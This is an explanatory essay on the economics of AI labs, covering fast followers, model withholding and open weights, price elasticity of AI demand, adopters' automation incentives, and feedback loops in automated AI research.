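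The real market is much larger than the one in the example. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $9 billion in seven weeks, nearly as much as it spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. It would have earned some of that revenue with a slightly worse model, so a seven-week lead is worth far less than $9 billion. Still, revenue on this scale helps explain how short leads can support so much research.

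### When a model can help build its successor

Automated research could make copying more valuable. Suppose lab A uses its first model to build a second, and the second to build a third. If A sells access to the third model, lab B can use it to build a fourth without having paid to develop the second or third. B would be a fast follower, a lab that builds on a leader's advance soon after it appears and at lower cost.

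Say each of A's first three models cost $3 billion to develop. The fourth needs $2 billion of computing for training and experiments, and A spends another $300 million running the third model to do the research. If A's gross margin is 85%, B must pay A $2 billion for the same research.

| $ billion | Lab A | Lab B, if A's margin is 85% | Lab B, if A sells at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three models | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
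| Training and experiments for the fourth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI research work on the fourth | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Price competition makes this shortcut cheaper. When A's margins are high, B has to pay A an extra $1.7 billion, which partly compensates A for helping a competitor. If a price war brings the price down to marginal cost, B can use A's model for research as cheaply as A can.

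A's disadvantage is smaller than the table suggests if customers have already paid for its first three models, because A can then afford to build the fourth on the same terms as B. The shortcut matters more when A is deciding whether to start the series, because A must then expect less profit from the later models.

Buying access to A's model also doesn't give B the code, data and experimental records that A's researchers use with it, and B can't necessarily learn from the model how A trained it. B would have to redo some of this work, though the model could help.

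A could ban B from using the model in this way, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a request to fix training software looks much like any other programming request. Limiting each customer's use would probably work better. In the example, B needs $2 billion of use at A's prices, thousands of times the $320,000 of answers in the distillation example. A company would find it very hard to hide that much use among false accounts.

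A's most effective reply is to keep its best model for itself and sell only weaker models, specialised ones or products that the best model helped to make. A short delay might be enough. If building the next model takes six months and A keeps each model to itself for three, B starts and finishes three months after A. If AI cuts the building time to one month, A will have built three more models by the time B gets access to each one. The same delay therefore protects A better when research is faster, unless somebody steals the weights.

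### Selling a model or keeping it

Low prices might lead labs to stop selling their best models. Suppose a lab spends $10 million setting up customer support, a website and monitoring for misuse. If it is the only seller, it earns $100 million. If several labs sell equally good models, competition reduces their earnings to about zero, and each loses its $10 million.

| | No rival sells | A rival sells |
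|---|---|---|
| Lab sells its model | $90 million profit | $10 million loss |
| Lab keeps its model | Nothing | Nothing |

Each lab would most like to be the only seller, but would prefer nobody selling to everybody selling. The labs might keep their models to themselves without an agreement if each thought the others would respond to a sale by selling too. This seems unlikely to last, since any lab could make $90 million by selling first. If five labs each left the decision partly to chance, as in the earlier example of whether to build a model, each would sell with a probability of 44%, and there would be only a 6% chance that nobody sold.

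Real labs have already paid to set up their sales operations, and Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. A more important drawback of selling is that it uses chips and may help rivals.

The next table uses the earlier example of better models, in which A can sell a billion tasks a year. A's current model makes a task worth $10 to users, and the model it has just built makes a task worth $12.

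| Value of a task with the best rival model | A's yearly profit if it sells only the old model | A's yearly profit if it sells the new model | Yearly cost of keeping the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 | Nothing | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $12 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

When A is ahead, it gives up about $500 million by keeping its new model to itself for three months. A month's lead is worth $167 million, so withholding the model pays only if it later gives A more than three extra months of lead. Delaying B by three months isn't quite enough, but it could be if AI research were moving so fast that A could build several models in that time.

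If a rival already sells a model as good as A's new one, price competition would eliminate A's profit from selling it, so A loses nothing by keeping it for internal use. But keeping it no longer protects A from followers, who can learn from the rival's model. Without profit from sales, A would also have to rely on investors for money.

So far, labs have usually sold their best models fairly soon. OpenAI's o3 was one exception. OpenAI announced it in December 2024, invited outside researchers to test its safety, and put it on sale in April 2025, according to the dates in Epoch AI's database. That delay of almost four months is longer than any model since GPT-4 has stayed in the lead.

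In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. This early access was meant to give defenders a head start. Restricting access like this also leaves rivals with less to copy, whether or not the lab intends it to. AISI considered Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in April as well.

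Epoch AI writes that leading labs hold back models for commercial and competitive reasons as well as for safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because a lab needn't announce a model it uses only internally. But the lost revenue must discourage long delays. Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so withholding every new model for six months would put most of its business at risk.

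### Why some developers give models away

Rivals can use a model as soon as its weights are released, so releasing them seems like a poor way to profit from research. Jamison and Yu tried to explain why companies do it anyway. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, such as its licence and how much its owner disclosed about the training data, and counted how many outside developers built on it through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

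In Jamison and Yu's theory, opening a model helps competitors but also attracts developers. Developers can bring in money soon, for example if the owner sells hosting. They can also help the owner improve its next model by finding faults in the current one and publishing useful data and ways of adapting it. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. Qwen was the only owner with a short-term benefit clearly above zero. They conclude that owners open their models mainly for the long-term benefits.

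They also estimate that 100 more outside developers raise the quality of the owner's next model by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is large, since the median model scored only 0.17. But the average model in this part of their data had 24 developers, which would add about 0.01, and the estimate is only weakly significant.

The long-term benefit is harder to establish. Jamison and Yu assume that owners choose the most profitable level of openness, so they tend to attribute any openness that the short-term benefit can't explain to long-term value. If Meta had released Llama to hurt OpenAI, or had made a mistake, they could still estimate a large long-term benefit. Their theory also leaves out most of the competition from closed models.

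They found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models improve. Their estimate of its effect on a model's popularity is:

6.453 − 14.923 × the model's quality

The effect is about 3.9 for the median model, reaches zero at a quality of 0.43, and is −2.1 for the best model in the data. One possible reason is that the best models are too large for most developers to run themselves, so having the weights is less useful. A lab can also earn more from paid access to a very good model, so it gives up more revenue by releasing the model for free.

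Some companies have behaved as this would predict. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) notes that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark was within three points of the best model then available. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it began selling GPT-5, which scored nine points higher.

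Moonshot is an exception, since it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model was only about two months behind the frontier. American companies can host Moonshot's open models for customers who wouldn't send their data to China, so Moonshot may have less to lose by releasing the weights. Amazon has a more obvious reason to release Ergo, because it can earn money by renting out the computers that run it.

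Xu and colleagues consider a lab that sells its model to a company that adapts it for users. As the company works with the model, it learns the model's weaknesses and how to get good results from it. If a rival model appears later, the company would have to relearn some of this to switch. Greater openness makes the lab's model easier to adapt, but it also gives the company tools and information it can reuse with the rival's model.

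Xu and colleagues find that the lab's best strategy depends on how much the company learns. If the company learns little, the lab can't keep it as a customer for long, so the lab is as open as possible and charges a high fee while it can. If the company learns more, the lab keeps the fee high but becomes less open, to make switching harder. If the company learns even more, the lab cuts the fee and opens up again, because heavy use now makes the company likely to stay.

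In the last case, the lab can keep earning from its customer after a rival has matched its model. This protection is weaker if the customer's experience is also useful with other models. Requiring labs to be fully open can also backfire, because a lab that no longer expects to keep its customer has no reason to offer a low fee at the start. The customer may then pay more and do less with the model.

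## Who automates ordinary work when AI is cheap

When rivals quickly match a lab's models, the lab gains little from making ordinary work easier to automate. Its customers gain more, because competition lowers the price they pay for the same models. A price war can therefore shift the incentive to automate from labs to adopters. How far it shifts depends on what else adopters have to pay for.

### The adopter's decision

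A firm saves money by automating a task if:

model price + integration cost < cost of labour

The integration cost is what the firm spends per task on fitting AI into its work. It includes connecting the model to the firm's systems, preparing data, training staff and checking results.

Suppose a task costs $20 in labour and $8 in integration, and the lab's marginal cost is $3.

| | Monopoly | Competing labs |
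|---|---|---|
| Model price | $15 | $3 |
| Integration cost | $8 | $8 |
| Total cost with AI | $23 | $11 |
| Cost of labour | $20 | $20 |
| Firm's choice | Keeps its worker | Automates and saves $9 |
| Lab's profit from the task | Nothing | Nothing |

The monopolist makes no profit here because it makes no sale. The competing labs also make no profit, because they sell at cost, but only their lower price leads to automation.

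A monopolist that knew this firm's costs would charge it just under $12 and keep nearly all of the $9 gain. But it may have to charge everyone the same price. Suppose customers have a million tasks a year like this one, and 4 million others that cost $23 in labour. At just under $15, the monopolist sells only the 4 million and earns about $48 million. At just under $12, it sells all 5 million but earns about $45 million. So it charges just under $15, and people keep doing the other million tasks. At a price of $3, firms automate all 5 million and save $57 million a year.

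Integration costs also limit what labs can earn from the wage bill, which Erdil and Barnett considered the bigger opportunity. Even a monopolist can collect at most $12 of the $20 that this task costs in labour.

Big firms usually have a lower integration cost per task. The $8 integration cost might consist of $2 for checking and $6 for a $600,000 set-up spread over 100,000 tasks. A firm with 20,000 tasks would pay $30 per task for the same set-up, so it wouldn't automate even if the model were free.

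Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery that could use computer vision to inspect its ingredients. Checking food quality takes about 6% of a baker's time. With five bakers each costing $48,000 a year, the bakery could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. It would also struggle to turn the time saved into lower wage costs, since that time adds up to less than a third of one baker's job.

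### Who pays to make AI good at a job

So far we have assumed that the model can already do the task. Somebody has to pay for the examples, tests and training that make it good enough, and low prices can make that money hard to recover.

Suppose this would cost $30 million for the $20 task, and that firms have 5 million such tasks a year. If the model then sells at $3, firms save $9 per task, or $45 million a year in total. The investment would pay for itself in eight months, but not for any of the people who might make it:

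- A lab that sells at marginal cost recovers nothing.
- A firm with 100,000 of the tasks saves $900,000 a year, so it would need 33 years.
- A software company that charged $9 per task would recover the $30 million in a year, and its customers would still save $3 per task. But if a rival copied its product after three months and the price fell to $3, it would have recovered only $7.5 million.

In that case nobody develops the automation, even though the model is cheap. Firms could avoid this by sharing the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A firm with a fifth of the tasks could recover the cost by itself in just over three years, perhaps sooner if its rivals couldn't use the automation. A lab could also recover the cost by selling digital workers that customers find hard to replace.

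Adapting a model to a profession can take a lot of skilled work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how lawyers, engineers and other experts spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant. In the paper's theory, two firms pay a lab to fine-tune its model on their data, then compete to sell the resulting products. Stronger price competition reduces what each firm gains from a better product, so the firms may invest less in fine-tuning. In the same theory, cheaper computing benefits consumers and the lab but can reduce the two firms' profits.

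More work is worth automating when providers can sell each system to many firms. For computer vision, Brookings estimates that automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for work the technology could do. If providers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share could be as high as 88%. Prices would have to be low enough to attract small firms but high enough to cover the cost of developing each system. Fierce competition might push them too low to cover that cost.

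This problem is smaller for improvements that help with many kinds of work at once. A lab that makes its model better at following long instructions doesn't have to recover the cost from invoice processing or legal research alone. The problem is likely to be largest for specialised jobs that need their own data and tests.

### How use responds to price

Cheaper models bring in more money only if the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, is above 1. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 2% more and spend about 1% more in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they spend about 0.5% less. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on computer networks that combine cryptocurrency mining with useful work, proves this relationship and predicts that the elasticity for AI will be above 1, because lower prices make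 new uses worthwhile.

People often call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption soared after steam engines became more efficient. But he was writing about the amount of coal people burned, not the money coal companies earned. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) makes the same distinction between tokens and dollars.

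Token use grew enormously in 2026, and spending also grew quickly until the autumn. The first row of the table below uses figures for Ramp's business customers from the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper. The other rows use figures from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

| Customers and period | Tokens used | Average price per token | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
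| Ramp, January 2025 to April 2026 | 11-fold rise | 46% fall | 6-fold rise |
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November 2026 | 44-fold rise | 83% fall | 7.6-fold rise |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks compared with the previous four | 39% rise | 28% fall | No change |

Separate figures in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) also point to a slowdown. Spending on large models grew by 40% in October but by only 8% in November, although token use rose by 79%. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that Citadel Securities told its clients in September that overall AI spending was rising as tokens became cheaper. That was a reasonable reading of the data then, but by November it looked less certain.

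OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. The next table shows what would happen if the price halved and elasticity stayed constant.

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times as much | 19% fall |
| 1.0 | Twice as much | No change |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | 15% rise |
| 1.6 | 3 times as much | 52% rise |
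| 5.5 | 45 times as much | 23-fold rise |

Halving the price alone is unlikely to have made people use 45 times as many tokens. Better models and the spread of agents probably caused much of the growth in the second quarter. The later estimates also include growth from causes other than price, so the true elasticity could already be below 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but this is an overstatement because the measured elasticity was still 1.2.

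Other estimates of the elasticity are also close to 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 and saw limited scope for a Jevons effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.7 for a single model, which is probably too low. Customers should respond more to the price of one model than to the price of AI in general, because they can switch to another model. If the elasticity for one model were 0.7, the elasticity for the whole market should be even lower, and price cuts would reduce the industry's revenue. *State of AI* found that demand was inelastic overall, but that people put some very cheap, fast models to so many new uses that total token use soared.

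One lab can gain from a price cut even if the industry doesn't. When OpenAI discounted two models in summer 2026, daily use of GPT-5.6 Terra on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. After an 80% price cut, a 13.8-fold rise in use would nearly triple Luna's revenue. But most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs. Fradkin similarly found that some new models attract new users while others mostly take them from rivals.

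Labs' profits can fall even if total spending rises. Suppose a lab with a marginal cost of $2 per task cuts its price from $5 to $3, and use rises 2.5-fold. Its revenue rises by 50%, but its gross profit falls by 17%, because it earns $1 per task instead of $3.

The adopter's rule suggests one reason demand might become less sensitive to price as AI gets cheaper. When the model costs $15 and integration costs $8, a 10% cut in the model's price reduces the total cost by 6.5%. When the model costs $3, the same cut reduces the total by 2.7%, and at 30 cents by only 0.4%. Further price cuts then lead few firms to automate anything new, unless integration becomes cheaper too.

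These figures have two other limitations. OpenRouter's data exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from labs, which bring in most of the labs' revenue. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) contrasts a 4.7-fold rise in spending among Ramp's customers with a 13.6-fold rise in Anthropic's sales. The gap may exist because Anthropic took business from rivals, or because Ramp's customers aren't typical. Token counts also don't measure how much work is automated, because a firm that moves its agents to a cheaper model and lets them run for longer uses more tokens without necessarily automating more work.

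### What users gain

Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they pay for it. The figure comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single amount, chosen at random for each person from seven between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion.

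By comparison, they put the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025, about a twelfth as much. Counting only American revenue would widen the gap, but including sales to businesses would narrow it. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the benefit to Americans at $97 billion in 2024, when the same four companies made about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. Such a large gap isn't unusual. The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

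The benefit is very unevenly spread. Half of users said they would give up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion a year, not much more than the four companies' consumer revenue. But 12% refused even $500, so the average could be higher than $124.50. The question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if offered real money.

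Labs couldn't collect most of the $172 billion by raising their prices, because someone who objects to the price of ChatGPT can switch to Gemini instead of giving up all AI tools. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this might mean that the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

The study is about people using chatbots, not firms replacing workers, but the two overlap. Nearly half of the users said they used AI for work, and 12% of all users said it supported more than half of their work. Some employees are probably automating parts of their own jobs, and may keep the time they save without their employer noticing.

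### When adopters compete with one another

Adopters might also automate more than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost demand. This problem comes from competition among adopters rather than among labs, so it could happen even if every adopter bought its AI from the same monopolist.

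Suppose automating a task saves a firm $10, but the displaced worker then spends $30 less on the industry's products. The firms share this loss equally.

| Number of firms | Saving to the firm that automates | Its share of the lost demand | Its gain or loss | Gain or loss for all the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $30 | $20 loss | $20 loss |
| 2 | $10 | $15 | $5 loss | $20 loss |
| 5 | $10 | $6 | $4 gain | $20 loss |

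With one or two firms, no firm automates. With five, each firm gains $4 by automating a task, whatever the others do. But if all five automate one task, each saves $10 and loses $30 of sales, leaving it $20 worse off. A firm that held back while the other four automated would lose $24. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. It arises when the number of firms exceeds the lost demand divided by the saving. That ratio is three in this example, so the dilemma arises with four or more firms.

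In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' theory, the two amounts are:

- Saving = wage − cost of AI
- Lost demand = wage × share of income that workers spend on the industry's products × share of lost wages that they don't recover

The $10 saving and $30 of lost demand could come from a task that costs $40 in wages and $30 with AI, if the workers who did it spend three-quarters of their income on the industry's products and find no other work. If the cost of AI fell to $5, the saving would be $35, more than the lost demand, and the firms would be better off if they all automated. So the starkest version of the trap needs AI that is only slightly cheaper than labour.

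A milder version remains if each further task is harder to automate than the last. In one illustration, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost wages. Given the assumed integration costs, the firms automate 65% of tasks, though 35% would be most profitable for them as a group. If AI cost 10% of the wage, they would automate 85%, and the most profitable share for the group would be 55%. Cheaper AI thus leads to more automation but leaves the excess at 30 percentage points. AI that also produces more than a worker does would increase the excess, because each firm would automate partly to take sales from the others.

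The weakest assumption is about where workers spend their money. Insurance clerks don't spend half their income on insurance, so an insurer that automates loses almost none of its own industry's sales. The theory makes more sense for the economy as a whole, where workers' spending pays for what firms sell. At that scale, though, the savings from automation also matter, because owners spend or invest some of their extra profit, and customers who pay less for one thing can buy more of another. The basic theory leaves out owners' spending and keeps output fixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that including owners' spending shrinks the excess automation, and accept that their measure of welfare understates what people gain from lower prices.

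Whether firms automate too much or too little depends just as much on what happens to displaced workers. If they found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little because each would receive only part of the extra demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting earnings losses. They also show that falling wages would weaken firms' incentive to automate but would not eliminate excess automation.

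The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes other firms. In the example with five firms, the tax would be $24. A monopoly lab could have a similar effect by accident, since raising its price by more than $4 would stop all five firms from automating. A price war among labs would keep prices too low to have this effect.

There is little sign of the trap so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and that its chief executive expected most companies to follow within a year. This example shows only that firms are willing to replace workers. The job cuts that American companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026 were less than 0.1% of all jobs, too few for the workers' lost spending to matter much.

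### Why adoption lags behind falling prices

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the share of businesses using AI is approaching 100%. But firms differ hugely in how much they use it. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026 the top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, the top 10% spent $650, and the median firm spent $11.95. For most American workers, $11.95 is less than an hour's pay. These firms can all buy the same models at much the same prices, so price can't explain the roughly 600-fold gap between the top 1% and the median firm.

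Some of the gap exists because a software company has more work for a coding agent than a restaurant does. Integration costs probably explain some of the rest. Brookings estimates that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its computer vision work, and that costs would have to fall exponentially for the share to rise steadily. These estimates may be too pessimistic for language models, which a firm can often instruct in plain English instead of building a system for each task. But someone still has to give the model access to the right records and check what it does.

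Firms also have to change how they work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* notes that reorganising firms and supply chains typically takes longer than adopting a new technology. One result is what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on training and new processes, and the gains show up in productivity figures only later. Cheaper tokens don't shorten this delay much.

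Bills for agents are hard to predict because the firm pays for every step and doesn't know beforehand how many steps a task will take. The median business with AI accounts connected to Ramp used nine models in April 2026, which makes costs even harder to track. A manager who knows exactly what a worker costs may hesitate to replace them with an agent whose bill is uncertain, even if it is lower on average.

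Kharazian told Phillips that the firms using AI the most were also slowing their spending the fastest, because "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done." Fortune (2026) similarly reported in September that companies were moving to mid-priced models such as Terra and Sonnet. These firms seem to be saving part of the money from price cuts instead of spending it on more automation. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* suggests that summer holidays also reduced spending in August, but those holidays can't explain the slowdown in November.

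For many tasks, a model's quality matters more than its price. Suppose a worker costs $20 per task, and AI fails at half the tasks, which a person then has to redo. The average cost with AI is $21 per task ($3 for the model, $8 for integration and $10 for redoing failures), so the firm keeps its worker. Making the model free would cut the average to $18, while lowering its failure rate to 30% at the same $3 price would cut it to $17. A lab would therefore encourage adoption more by improving its model this much than by giving the current one away.

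## What decides how far labs automate their own research

A lab deciding whether to use AI for its research compares the cost of using AI with the cost of using people, much as a firm does when deciding whether to use AI to pay its invoices. But the lab already has the model, so it pays for computing instead of paying the market price for AI.

### Getting the same research for less

Suppose a lab wants to test a small change to its training software. A researcher could do the job for $700 in pay. AI could do it with $200 of computing and $300 of a researcher's time to plan the test and check the result. AI saves $200 on each job, whether the lab makes a large profit on its sales or none.

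The size of the budget doesn't affect this choice either. A lab that spends $7 million on such jobs can do 10,000 of them with researchers alone or 14,000 with AI. A lab with a tenth of the money can do 1,000 or 1,400. A price war might force a lab to cut its research budget, but the lab would still get more jobs done by using AI.

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, separate the two decisions in the same way. In their theory, a lab chooses how much research to do, then looks for the cheapest mix of computing and labour that produces it.

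The two decisions still affect each other. Suppose some jobs would earn the lab $600 each. They aren't worth doing if they cost $700 without AI, but they are if they cost $500 with it, so automation could lead the lab to spend more on research in total. If a price war then reduced the value of those jobs to $400, the lab would drop them again, though AI would still be the cheaper way to do the remaining jobs.

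Competition could push a lab to automate research past the point where it saves money, because speed matters as well as cost. If AI can do overnight what takes a researcher a week, a lab in a close race might pay more to use AI in order to extend its lead.

### Computing that could have served customers

The $200 in the example is what the lab pays for its chips, but the true cost depends on what else it could do with them. Suppose the same computing could settle 100 invoices, at the usual marginal cost of $2 each. Using idle chips for research costs almost nothing, but if the lab has no idle chips and can't rent more, every research job means 100 fewer sales.

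| Price per invoice | Sales given up per research job | Total cost of using AI | Cheaper option | Gross profit on a billion invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | $800 | Researcher, at $700 | $3 billion |
| $3 | $300 | $600 | AI | $1 billion |
| $2 | $200 | $500 | AI | Nothing |

A lab with high margins can easily afford to automate its research, but it does better to keep its researchers doing this work and sell the computing power. Automation makes more sense for a lab with no margin, but its sales leave no money for research of any kind.

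This effect depends on a shortage of chips. If the lab could rent more for the usual $200, it wouldn't have to give up any sales, and AI would be cheaper than the researcher at every price in the table. If a shortage doubled the rent to $400, the lab that charges $5 would rent extra chips instead of turning customers away, and AI and the researcher would each cost it $700.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how large the effect could be. Its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7. Yet it used at least 73% of its computing for research and other internal purposes. Either it valued that research very highly, or it couldn't have sold much more computing at those prices. The second is probably part of the explanation, since Anthropic would have had to cut prices for its existing customers to attract many new ones.

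### When research needs more than researchers

AI can replace researchers' labour more easily than it can replace their experiments. If computing accounts for two-thirds of a lab's research spending, as it may at Anthropic, even free AI labour would cut that spending by at most a third, unless the AI also found ways to run fewer or smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can substitute for computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay. The two inputs are substitutes if a 1% change in their relative prices changes this ratio by more than 1%, and complements if it changes the ratio by less. If they are complements, a shortage of one limits how much a lab can gain from having more of the other.

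One study got opposite answers about whether labour can replace computing in AI research, depending on how it measured computing. With the ordinary measure, a 1% change in the relative price of labour and computing changed the ratio in which labs used them by about 2.6%, so they looked like good substitutes. When the study instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because computing became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive.

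Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. If labour can replace experiments, a lab with little money could make up for a shortage of chips by having AI design better and smaller tests. If it can't, AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the lab that could afford the most computing would gain the most from automation.

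### How research and revenue reinforce each other

Research budgets rarely stay fixed for long, because better models bring in more money, which can fund more research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this feedback would produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers.

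Better algorithms let a lab train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model then helps the lab find better algorithms. This "core feedback loop" can run without customers.

How far labs automate their own research depends on economic feedback loops. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more computing and data. The lab can use these to train a better model directly. It can also use the extra computing to run experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms.

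Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than one:

core loop + training loop + research loop > 1

If the total is above one, a 1% gain in capability eventually leads to a further gain of more than 1%. If it is below one, each gain leads to a smaller one, and the acceleration dies out.

The strength of each loop depends on how much each step affects the next:

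- If algorithms become 1% more efficient, the model becomes c% more capable.
- If the model becomes 1% more capable, the lab finds improvements k% faster and its revenue rises by y%.
- If the lab uses 1% more computing and data for training, the model becomes t% more capable.
- If the lab uses 1% more computing for research, it finds improvements r% faster.
- After each 1% improvement in algorithms, the next 1% takes h% longer to find.

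Cunningham and colleagues' condition then has these three terms:

- Core loop: c × k ÷ h
- Training loop: y × t
- Research loop: c × y × r ÷ h

The next table uses the made-up values c = 1, k = 0.3, y = 0.2, t = 1.5, r = 0.5 and h = 0.5. The last column halves y, so a better model brings in half as much extra revenue.

| Loop | Calculation | Strength | Strength if y is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
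| Training | 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Research | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.1 | 0.85 |

The acceleration continues with the original values but not with the lower value of y, even though the AI is just as good at research. The core loop would have to rise from 0.6 to more than 0.75 to make up the difference. Price competition could therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating, but only if the core loop is neither very weak nor strong enough to exceed one by itself.

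The economic loops depend on percentage changes, so halving a lab's margin doesn't necessarily halve them. A lab that always keeps 20% of its revenue instead of 40% still has 1% more to spend when its revenue rises by 1%. The loops weaken when a better model brings in less extra money, for example because rivals match it within weeks. They disappear if prices stay at marginal cost and nobody else funds the research.

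The economic loops also assume that a lab can buy more chips without pushing up their price. This is reasonable for one lab, but if all the labs earn more at once, some of the extra money will go to chipmakers through higher prices instead of buying more chips.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. These figures don't separate out the growth that came from better models. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, became a larger part of the total.

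AI might also get better at research without becoming much more useful to customers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers can check improvements in algorithms more easily than they can check most ordinary work. The core loop could then be strong while the economic loops stayed weak.

Even a strong core loop might last only a while. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the lab could train its model for half the cost, but it couldn't cut the cost further until somebody improved the other process.

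### How strong the core loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate for the core loop alone, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They haven't yet estimated the economic loops, which they expect to work more slowly.

Their data suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 7 points higher must triple the lab's research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

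One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point comes from comparing two Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold.

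An estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% corresponds to a core loop of about 0.6, as in the example above. If the estimate is right, economic loops with a combined strength above 0.4 would be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

But the estimate is fragile. The table shows how it changes under two other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
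| Cunningham and colleagues' main case | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

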